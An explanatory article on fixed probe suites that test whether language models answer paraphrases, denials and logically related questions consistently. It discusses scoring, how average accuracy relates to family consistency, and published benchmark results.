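# Fixed probe suites for testing the semantic consistency of language models

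## What consistency probes are

A consistency probe is a small set of linked questions that a tester puts to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether its answers fit together in meaning. A fixed probe suite is a collection of these sets that stays unchanged from one model to the next. It tests semantic alignment: agreement between the answers and what the questions mean, which is a separate matter from whether an AI system shares human values. (Researchers also use "probe" for a classifier trained on a model's internal activity, a different tool.)

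Take four yes/no questions about the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937:

- Claim: Did the Golden Gate Bridge open before 1940?
- Paraphrase: Did the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge take place earlier than 1940?
- Denial: Is it true that the Golden Gate Bridge did not open before 1940?
- Consequence: Did the Golden Gate Bridge open before 1950?

The claim is the base question. The other three are variants, each made by changing the base question in one stated way. The four together form a family.

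| Claim | Paraphrase | Denial | Consequence | Can these answers stand together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes | Yes, and all four are right |
| no | no | yes | yes | Yes, if the bridge opened in the 1940s |
| no | no | yes | no | Yes, if it opened in 1950 or later |
| yes | no | no | yes | No: two answers to one question |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | No: the claim and its denial are both true |
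| no | no | no | yes | No: the claim and its denial are both false |
| yes | yes | no | no | No: open before 1940 but not before 1950 |

Four yes/no questions allow sixteen sets of answers, but only the three in the top rows are consistent. The paraphrase must get the same answer as the claim, and the denial must get the opposite one. If the answer to the claim is yes, the consequence must also get a yes, but if it is no, the consequence can get either answer.

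Some of the thirteen impossible sets contain mostly correct answers. A model that says yes to everything gets three of the four questions right, yet affirms both a claim and its denial. A model that puts the opening in 1955 gets all four wrong without contradicting itself. There are therefore two measures. The agreement score is the share of families whose answers obey the rules, whether or not they are true. Family consistency is the share in which the model gets every question right. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses this stricter measure for its families of five.

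### The general form of a check

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, write every check of this sort as a pair of relations. If the questions stand in relation R, the answers must stand in relation S:

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ))

Here F(x) is the model's answer to question x. Paleka and colleagues study forecasts, so F(x) is a probability between 0 and 1, but the same rules cover yes/no answers if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The bridge family uses three of them:

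- If P and Q mean the same, then F(P) = F(Q).
- For a claim and its denial, F(P) + F(not P) = 1.
- If P implies Q, then F(P) ≤ F(Q).

The model that says yes to everything breaks the rule for denials, since 1 + 1 = 2.

Consistency probes don't need an answer key. The true answers obey S, so if a model's answers break S, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not show which (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*). In the paper's example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, and a tester could check this years before the tournament. The method suits any field in which nobody can grade the answers one by one, such as the evaluation of chess positions by engines that play better than any human. One violation proves that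 a model is inconsistent, but passing any number of checks does not prove that it is consistent.

The tester does need the right relation, which is easier to get wrong than it looks. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the R and S form to argue that developers should train models on groups of related answers and not on single ones. They pair "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" with "the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period", under the rule that contradictory statements must get contradictory answers. This works in the setting they describe, where the model has just learned the first statement as a fact. As a general test, the rule would wrongly penalize a well-informed model, which rejects both statements because both are false. A model must accept exactly one of two statements only when one is the exact denial of the other; if they merely exclude each other,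 it can accept at most one. When in doubt, the weaker rule is safer. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, observes that a wrongly stated relation leads a sound statistical test to refute the wrong thing, whereas weakening a relation can only make the test miss faults.

### Accuracy, calibration and faithfulness

The bridge family already separates consistency from accuracy, and the two need not rise together in practice. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write something to a specification and then judge whether the result met it. The models that were more consistent across the two tasks also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes in a physician-validated set, even after an adjustment for benchmark performance. This correlation across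 ten models in one medical setting does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does show that a high consistency score does not guarantee reliability.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that a calibrated model can still be inconsistent, because calibration is an average over many cases. For example, it can give a probability of 0.7 that a claim has support and 0.6 that it lacks support, which add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

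Kato gives a cleaner counterexample, restated here in terms of weather. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Asked whether it will rain, a model gives a probability of 1 on every rainy day and 0 on every dry day. Asked whether it will stay dry, it gives 0.5 every day. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the two probabilities add up to 1.5 on rainy days and 0.5 on dry ones, when they should add up to 1. A model can also be coherent but badly calibrated. If it gives 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for dry weather every day, its calibration is poor, but its answers are coherent because a single probability distribution could produce them all. Checking coherence requires only the relation between the questions, not the record of outcomes needed to check calibration.

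An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models often took their answer from a hint in the prompt and never mentioned the hint in their written reasoning. Testers usually check for faithfulness by changing the input and seeing whether the answer and explanation change together. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests do not measure faithfulness at all, because they compare only outputs, and a model could produce its answer by one internal process and a matching explanation by another. Passing is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

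Pres and colleagues instead treat calibration and faithfulness as special cases of self-consistency, in which a model's description of itself has to match its behaviour. That may be a good way to organise training, but for a tester it obscures the one feature that makes consistency probes easy to run, which is that they need no source of truth outside the model. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that calibration does need one.

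"Self-consistency" is also a common name for a method of improving a model's answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the name for sampling several lines of reasoning from the model and returning the final answer that most of them reach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses the term in this sense. The method takes a majority vote on each question separately, so a model using it could still answer yes to both a claim and its denial. From here on, self-consistency means a model's agreement with itself, not the majority vote.

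### The kinds of test, and what "fixed" means

Contradiction tests reword or negate a claim, as the bridge family does. Logic tests apply a formal rule. For example, a model that accepts "if it is raining, the ground is wet" should also accept "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Probability tests check whether the probabilities a model gives are coherent, for instance whether those of three labels add up to 1 when exactly one label applies. Self-consistency tests repeat a question in another run, turn or role. In one test by Mancoridis and Hitzig, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to answer it. Dependency tests change a premise and check that the answers that depend on it change and the others don't. A factual answer, for example, should not depend on the user's stated opinion.

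A suite is fixed when every model gets the same questions in the same wording, under the same settings, with the same scoring. One example is Gu and Chen's benchmark, CRTBench, which has 1,750 questions in 350 families. The standard instruction was to reply with exactly one of "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and a single pattern-matching program extracted the answers. Gu and Chen set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0. OpenAI's o4-mini has no such control, so its settings could not match the others. Testers can report differences like this when they can't remove them.

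Li and colleagues faced a harder version of the same problem, because asking two very different systems identical questions is not enough to make the test the same. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model with openly available weights. Qwen has no built-in probability output, so they had to choose a readout, which is a way of taking an answer from a model. They used both the probability of the first word of the reply and a probability that the model wrote out. They also rounded Qwen's numbers to two decimals to match Jev's.

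Mancoridis and Hitzig's suite is only partly fixed. All ten models start from the same benchmark questions, but each model names the underlying concept and writes the material that it later judges. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, but a weaker basis for ranking models, because a gap between two scores can come from differences in the items as well as in the models. A fully fixed suite avoids this problem, though its questions can end up in training data.

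### From software testing to language models

The idea of checking relations between answers is older than language models. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) wanted to test programs whose correct output was impractical to work out. One example was a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Verifying that a route is the shortest may be impractical, but if every link runs both ways, swapping the start and the end must give the same distance, though not necessarily the same route. They also split the route at a point along the way and checked that the two partial distances added up to the whole. Software testers call such rules metamorphic relations, which *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) says specify "how the outputs should vary in response to specific input changes". Fluri and colleagues describe their own checks as an instance of metamorphic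 testing.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of testing to language software in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced CheckList, a method and tool for writing tests. Some CheckList tests are simple questions with known answers. Others need no answer key because they check how the output changes when the input is altered. In an invariance test, the output should stay the same. For example, changing the place name in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a program reads the tweet as positive or negative. Google's commercial sentiment model failed this test in 20.8% of cases in late 2019. In a directional test, the output may change in only one direction, so adding "You are lame." must not make a program rate a tweet as more positive. Users could save a suite and run it on other models, which makes it close to a fixed suite.

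*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 hand-checked sentence patterns for 38 factual relations. ParaRel tests whether a model fills in a blank the same way when the sentence is reworded, for example from "Homeland premiered on ..." to "Homeland originally aired on ...". The most consistent of the seven models tested, a large version of Google's BERT, gave matching answers to 61.1% of paraphrase pairs.

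Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, then tried to put the field in order. They divide consistency into semantic (same meaning, same answer), logical and factual, and split the logical kind into four:

- Negational: opposite meanings get different answers.
- Symmetric: swapping two inputs changes nothing where their order is irrelevant.
- Transitive: if X leads to Y and Y to Z, then X leads to Z.
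- Additive: two texts that get the same label separately keep it when joined.

They also warn that logical rules hold only for some tasks, a warning suite writers still need. For example, a sentence denying that a footballer has signed a new contract is still about sport, so a topic classifier should not change its answer. Their factual type of consistency fits less well, because they define it as not contradicting common facts or the given context, and the first half of that definition is accuracy. They left this type out of their 19 test cases, saying that good benchmarks for it already existed.

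*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers create a definition to fit their own study, some use a very broad one, and some give none. A few of the definitions contradict each other. The survey found informal types of consistency as well as those that follow formal logic. One informal type is moral consistency, which means holding non-contradictory values across situations. Novikova and colleagues call for standard terms. Definitions are also often disputed in language model benchmarks more generally. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of these benchmarks, coded the definition of the thing measured as contested 225 times and as widely agreed 203 times.

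To interpret a consistency score, readers need to know which relation it covers and whether it also requires answers to be true. In their ParaRel evaluation, Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject of the sentence and always gives the most common answer for the relation, such as the same television network for every programme. This baseline scores 100% on consistency but 23.1% on their combined measure, which also requires the answers to be correct.

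## How an average score hides contradictions

Suppose a suite has 100 families of five questions, and a model answers 475 of the 500 questions correctly, an average accuracy of 95%. Its family consistency, the share of families it gets entirely right, depends on how the 25 wrong answers are distributed. If they fall in 25 different families, the model's family consistency is 75%. If they are all the answers in five families, it is 95%. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected family consistency is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

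A model that gets every variant in five families wrong may only have five facts wrong, such as believing that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1955. If the errors are instead spread over 25 families, the model is contradicting itself within those families, at least where the variants are paraphrases or denials.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out the limits for families of any size. Written as shares, with k questions per family and an average accuracy of A, they are:

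max(0, 1 − k(1 − A)) ≤ family consistency ≤ A

The lower limit comes from spreading the errors so thinly that each one spoils a different family, and the upper limit from packing them into as few families as possible. For families of five:

| Average accuracy | Lowest family consistency | If errors are independent | Highest family consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
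| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |

When errors are rare, independent errors seldom occur in the same family, so the result is close to the lower limit. At 80% accuracy, there are enough errors for every family to contain at least one, so the average is a very poor measure of consistency.

Family consistency depends on family size as well as accuracy. If errors are independent and accuracy is 95%, family consistency is about 90% for pairs but only 36% for families of twenty. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of grade-school maths problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. The 38.2% is a real finding about Phi-4, but it isn't comparable with a score from families of five.

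The limits apply to average accuracy over all the questions in a family, but many papers report only base accuracy, the share of base questions that the model gets right. Family consistency can't be higher than base accuracy, but it can be as low as zero. A model that got every base question right and one variant wrong in every family would score 100% on base accuracy and 0% on family consistency.

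Readers can also use the limits to check what a published score implies. *InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, gives each problem in four equivalent forms and reports full-consistency rates below 5% for most of its 15 models. If full consistency means getting all four forms right, a model below 5% averaged at most about 76% across the forms, so its low consistency rate reflects a lot of ordinary error as well as any inconsistency.

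Errors can also cancel out across wordings. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks and put them to 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1. Average accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on a set of maths problems in their original wording, and its majority result across all the wordings also scored 79.2%, but the two results differed on 9.7% of the problems. Faghih and colleagues attribute this kind of stability to offsetting errors, with some answers going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

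### Contradictions at 98.9% accuracy

Gu and Chen's CRTBench, published in July 2026, is a clear example because it records which change of wording led to each failure. Its 350 families cover seven kinds of reasoning, with 50 families each: propositional logic, syllogisms, De Morgan's laws, quantifiers ("all" and "some"), inferences with several steps, nested negation, and conditional fallacies. Every family has a base question and four variants, drawn from six transformations. In one family, the base question states that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. It illustrates the first four transformations:

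- Contrapositive (290 families): the rule becomes "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining".
- Double negation (350): the question becomes whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- Denial, which Gu and Chen call a negation flip (350): the question becomes whether the ground is not wet, so the right answer changes from yes to no.
- Passive voice (300): the question becomes whether the ground is made wet. This is a control, since it changes the grammar and leaves the logic alone.
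- De Morgan (50): "not both A and B" becomes "not A or not B", or the same kind of swap for "or".
- Quantifier rewrite (60): a statement such as "all cats are mammals" becomes "there is no cat that is not a mammal".

Gu and Chen ran five models in April 2026. They ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini at two settings for how much the model reasons before it answers, and "high" in the table marks the high setting. All figures are percentages.

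| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contra-positive | Double negation | Denial | Passive | De Morgan | Quantifier rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 100 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 | 100 | 78.3 |
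| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 100 | 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 100 | 90.0 |

GPT-5.4-mini and o4-mini scored almost the same on base questions, with 346 and 345 right out of 350. But GPT-5.4-mini got only 211 families entirely right, while o4-mini got 339. GPT-5.4-mini failed 139 families but missed only four base questions, so in at least 135 of them it answered the base question correctly and then contradicted that answer.

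GPT-5.4-mini rarely failed on the passive voice but failed on contrapositives more than a quarter of the time. Asking it to think step by step raised its family consistency only slightly, from 60.3% to 61.7%. High reasoning effort raised it to 85.4%, though base accuracy fell by almost 3 points. Someone choosing between the two settings by base accuracy would have picked the one in which the model contradicts itself more.

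The questions come from templates, and some have questionable wording. The results also cover only one prompt and models that newer ones have since surpassed. Still, the comparison between GPT-5.4-mini and o4-mini convincingly shows that two models can have the same accuracy but very different consistency.

### Consistency scores are averages too

GPT-5.4 had a family consistency of 86.6% with no extra reasoning and 86.6% with high reasoning effort, which looks as if the setting made no difference. The scores for the seven kinds of reasoning show otherwise:

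| Kind of reasoning | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers | 92% | 20% |
| Several-step inference | 100% | 100% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |

GPT-5.4 failed 47 families without extra reasoning and 47 with it, but they were mostly different families. With extra reasoning, failures on nested negation fell from 25 to three, while failures on quantifiers rose from four to 40. The overall scores match only because each category has 50 families. Extra reasoning would have appeared to help a lot in a suite with more nested negation, and to do harm in one with more quantifier questions.

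Gu and Chen examined the answers to the 250 quantifier questions. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" five times without extra reasoning and 119 times with it, and that answer was wrong every time. They interpret this as excessive caution. If the quantifier families are excluded, high reasoning effort raises family consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%.

This category is also one of the few with figures for both family consistency and average accuracy over all five versions. With high reasoning effort, accuracy was 52.4%. If errors at that rate had been independent, family consistency would have been about 4%, but it was 20%. The wrong answers were concentrated in certain families, as one would expect if some problems made the model hesitate however they were asked. Without extra reasoning, accuracy was 98.0% and family consistency was 92%, close to the 90% that independent errors would give.

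### How much of the gap is arithmetic

A score that requires five right answers can't be higher than one that requires only the first of the five. A sceptic could therefore say that GPT-5.4-mini's drop from 98.9% to 60.3% comes from the scoring and reveals nothing new about the model. One way to test this is to multiply its rates for the four most common transformations:

0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57

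If the four transformations caused failures independently, about 57% of families would have survived all four, and 60.3% did. A few separately difficult rewordings would produce a gap of roughly this size, so there is no need to suppose that the model has a further tendency to contradict itself.

The calculation is only approximate. Of the 350 families, 60 have no contrapositive and 50 have no passive, and allowing for the actual mix of transformations raises the estimate to about 60%. The rates are also not independent, because they average over easy and hard kinds of reasoning and all four depend on the same base answer. Gu and Chen define each rate as the share of families with both the base question and the variant right. But o4-mini has 99.1% for denials, which every family includes, and only 98.6% for base questions, which is impossible if a denial counts only when the base answer is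 also right. The rates therefore probably record whether the variant's answer agreed with the base answer, right or wrong. With 350 families, the observed score also has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too large to tell whether 57% or 60% is the better estimate.

Part of the gap also comes from comparing family consistency with accuracy on the base questions, which were the easy ones. The published rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini answered about 90% of all 1,750 questions correctly. If its errors were independent, that accuracy would give a family consistency of about 59%.

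The contradictions are still real, but the separate rates for each transformation are more useful than the headline figure of 60.3%. That figure mostly restates those rates, but it hides the problems they show with contrapositives and double negation. If GPT-5.4-mini had handled contrapositives as well as passives, the same multiplication would give 78%.

Readers can quickly compare any published gap between accuracy and consistency with the gap that independent errors would produce. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* (2026) covers 18 models and 493 sets of logically related questions. Its strongest model, GPT-4.1, had 83.0% accuracy and 46.7% consistency over whole sets. The sets average just under four questions, so independent errors would give about 49% consistency. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lose far more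 from rewording than they gain. Much of that difference arises because a model that scores 93% can gain at most 7 points but can lose 93.

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested the sceptic's objection. It asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, using 50 theorems and several rewordings of each. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 96%, and the share of theorems that a model got right in every wording ranged from 50% to 82%. Thomas and Thomas then shuffled each model's right and wrong marks at random across all the questions, 10,000 times, which keeps the model's accuracy but breaks any link between the wordings of one theorem. The shuffled marks produced a 40-point spread between models, wider than the real spread of 32 points, so differences in accuracy are enough to account for most of the real spread. But the real shares were about 9 points higher on average than the shuffled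 ones, because a model that failed one wording of a theorem was more likely than chance to fail another.

Thomas and Thomas controlled for difficulty by looking only at the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. On an expanded set of 103 theorems, which includes the first 50, the figures were 9.5% and 41.7%. These rates are better evidence of a difference between models than a raw gap between accuracy and consistency, because all the models start from 100%. The rates would still rise if each theorem had more rewordings, so they are comparable only between models that answered the same set.

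Johnson and Marasović compare a model with hypothetical models of the same accuracy. Their measure, relative consistency, is based on every possible way of distributing the same number of right answers among the families. It is the share of these arrangements in which family consistency is no higher than the model's own. In one of their examples, with 100 pairs of questions, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% family consistency has a relative consistency of 93%, while a model with 75% accuracy and 55% family consistency has one of only 37%. The second model is the better one to use, but the first is more consistent than its accuracy would suggest. As Johnson and Marasović acknowledge, the method treats all questions as equally hard, and CRTBench's contrapositives and passives are far from equally hard.

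Consistency can also improve while accuracy stays the same, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the improvement. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) used a logic solver to find and repair conflicts among a model's answers to related questions. Their score for consistency over whole sets of questions rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on individual questions held steady.

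### Rewording whole benchmarks

CRTBench consists of questions written for the purpose. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded six multiple-choice benchmarks that developers already used to compare models, including MMLU, ARC-C and HellaSwag. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions, without using negations, and kept the answer options in the same order. They tested 34 models, most of them open models now well behind the best.

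On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings on 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and at least two different options on the rest. The average scores for single paraphrases don't show this disagreement. Across all the models, accuracy was 0.54 on both the first paraphrase and the fifth. Some of the disagreement may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, since Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked them by hand.

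The relationship between accuracy and consistency depended on model size. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent.

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they understand little of the question, but add that this doesn't explain why the models that change their answers least are also wrong most often. Some weak models may be choosing the same option number every time. This would explain why, in the paper's results, four of the weakest have identical scores on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. Models that did this would be perfectly consistent, like the ParaRel baseline that ignores the subject of the sentence,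 and a few of them could account for much of the negative correlation between consistency and accuracy.

Some of the positive correlation again follows from arithmetic. By the limits given earlier, a model that averages 95% over six wordings must get all six right on at least 70% of the questions, so a very accurate model can't be very inconsistent. The two scores tend to rise together among larger models, but one can't be calculated from the other, as the results for GPT-5.4-mini and o4-mini show.

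Most models also did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than they typically did with a random mix of wordings, and only one scored lower. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are reasonably reliable for ranking models but overestimate how good each one is.

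That reassurance about rankings holds when a test mixes wordings, because the quirks of any one phrasing average out. It is less safe when a test uses only one phrasing. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for answers of an exact length and changed only how they stated the limit. Among pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places when "Answer using exactly N words" became "Use no word count except N". Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth among eleven models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

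## Testing whether a claim survives rewording and denial

The bridge family contains two kinds of contradiction test, a paraphrase and a denial. Exclusive claims, translations and changes of format work in much the same way, each with its own rule:

| Pair | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Did the Golden Gate Bridge open before 1940?" and "Did the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge take place earlier than 1940?" | Same answer |
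| Claim and denial | The same claim and "Is it true that the Golden Gate Bridge did not open before 1940?" | Exactly one yes |
| Exclusive claims | "Did it open in 1937?" and "Did it open in 1938?" | At most one yes |
| Another language | The claim in English and in French | Same answer |
| Another format | The claim as a yes/no question and as a choice between "before 1940" and "1940 or later" | Same answer |

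### Paraphrases

Most of the work in building a paraphrase test is making sure that the meaning stays the same. For ParaRel, people did this by hand. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) instead had GPT-3.5 write its own paraphrases and translations, so the model being tested also determined which wordings counted as equivalent. It still gave conflicting answers, even about simple facts. This method doesn't suit a fixed suite because, like Mancoridis and Hitzig's test, it gives every model different questions.

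Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, built a fixed set for medicine, where small changes in wording can matter a great deal. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten rewordings of each of 200 multiple-choice questions, with the answer options kept in the same order. Because software that measures text similarity rates "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as alike, the team checked the rewordings with three classifiers that judge whether one text implies another. A rewording passed only if at least two classifiers judged that it and the original implied each other. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed, and 1,761 remained after a review by two language models and a clinician.

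The 16 models tested were small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the question set, they changed their answer on 7% to 17% of rewordings. On 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording changed the model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Recasting the question and putting clinical terms into everyday language caused the most changes. Abbreviations and the passive voice caused few, which matches the result for passives in CRTBench. Medical training made no consistent difference.

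The second measure needs careful interpretation because it ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. On the harder question set, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest instability score, 15%, but got only 29% of the original questions right. The highest score, 37%, belonged to a biomedical version of Qwen3-8B, which was also the most accurate model at 72%. The main results also come from compressed models. On the easier set, Llama 3.1 8B switched on 20% of questions when compressed and 12% at full precision, so a report should state which version it tested.

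### Claims and denials

A claim and its exact denial allow four patterns of answers:

| Claim | Denial | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The model accepts the claim |
| no | yes | The model rejects the claim |
| yes | yes | Contradiction, from a habit of agreeing if it recurs |
| no | no | Contradiction, from a habit of rejecting if it recurs |

One contradictory pair may only mean that the model misread a "not". A habit shows up over many pairs, and only if the tester counts the two kinds of contradiction separately. The total number of yes answers is no substitute, since it reveals only the difference between them:

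(pairs with yes to both) − (pairs with no to both) = total yes answers − number of pairs

A model with 50 contradictions of each kind therefore has the same total as a model with none.

The formula is also useful for reanalysing published results. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts in several wordings, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A consistent model says yes to exactly one of these. Braun concludes that, in English, models lean towards "no" however the question is worded. For this pair of wordings, though, the paper's counts show four of the five models leaning towards "yes". Llama 3.3 70B gave 4,414 yes answers to 3,394 pairs, so it must have said yes to both questions in at least 1,020 pairs. GPT-4o gave 3,335 yes answers, almost one per pair.

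The discrepancy arises because Braun compares "no" answers to the "disagree" question with rejections of the claim in a neutral version, although answering "no" to "disagree" means accepting the claim. All five models did choose the option listed first in the neutral version, such as "valid", less often in every yes/no wording than in the neutral version.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a habit of rejecting. It asked models whether an action was wise and then reversed the question. Three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral-24B said yes to "wise" 19–36% of the time and yes to "unwise" or "a mistake" 75–90% of the time, so they took the same cautious stance whichever way the question was asked. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B said yes to "wise" 15–20% of the time, but in all but one case they also said yes to the reversed wordings only 9–26% of the time. At those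 rates, they said no to both on at least 54% of questions. Asking only whether the actions were wise would have made both groups look equally cautious.

An action can be neither wise nor unwise, so answering "no" to both "Is this action wise?" and "Is this action unwise?" isn't strictly a contradiction. Replacing the second question with "Is it false that this action is wise?" would make the test stricter.

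Denial is harder for models when the question is open-ended. The models handled the denials in CRTBench well, but the answer there was usually yes or no. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city but Madrid is correct. They counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. On average, the models repeated that answer, which was now wrong, 37% to 71% of the time, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

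These failures are striking because the negated questions are easy. But the questions are also odd, so a model might treat one as a mistake and answer what the user probably meant. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but not whether people would ask them. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models fail to read negation literally than that they hold contradictory beliefs.

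When checking their 126,756 draft pairs, Yoon and colleagues discarded 17%, mostly because the "not" version no longer denied the whole original claim. The word "never" accounted for 84% of those failures, since a question like "What is never the capital of India?" adds a question about time. "Is it true that ... not ..." is a safer wording for probe writers, and it also avoids the ambiguity of questions like "Didn't the bridge open before 1940?"

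### Claims that exclude each other

Two claims can seem incompatible when they are not. For example, a city can have two million people within its official limits and three million in its wider urban area. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which sets rules for finding contradictions within a single response, counts two statements as contradictory only if they concern the same object under the same conditions, at the same time, and use the same method of measurement. A writer of exclusive pairs can apply these criteria by adding the year and the boundary to both questions about the city.

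Exclusivity is also the easiest of these rules to satisfy without knowing anything. A model that rejects every claim never accepts two incompatible ones, so it gets a perfect agreement score. This is an empty pass, meaning that the answers satisfy the check but carry no information. A suite can prevent this by covering all the possibilities. For example, it can ask separately whether the bridge opened before 1930, from 1930 to 1939, or in 1940 or later, so that exactly one answer must be yes.

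### Other languages and other formats

Translating a claim rewords it and also changes the names in it. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models hardly ever recall a fact consistently across languages when they fail to match the names across those languages. A suite can include a separate question about whether two names refer to the same thing, to help show whether a disagreement comes from the name or the fact.

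*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in eight languages. Of the claims a model judged correctly in English, it also judged an average of 84% correctly in another language, ranging from 71.5% for Mistral-7B to 90.3% for Qwen2.5-32B.

These figures make the models look more consistent across languages than they are. If a model's success in one language had nothing to do with its success in English, the share would equal its ordinary accuracy in that language. Mistral-7B's share was only about 7 points above its 64.9% accuracy outside English. Qwen2.5-32B's share was 90.3%, 13 points above its accuracy of 77.0%. Ahmad and colleagues took the translations from an existing dataset without reviewing them, so some of the disagreements may come from translation errors. The models tested are much less capable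 than the best models of late 2026.

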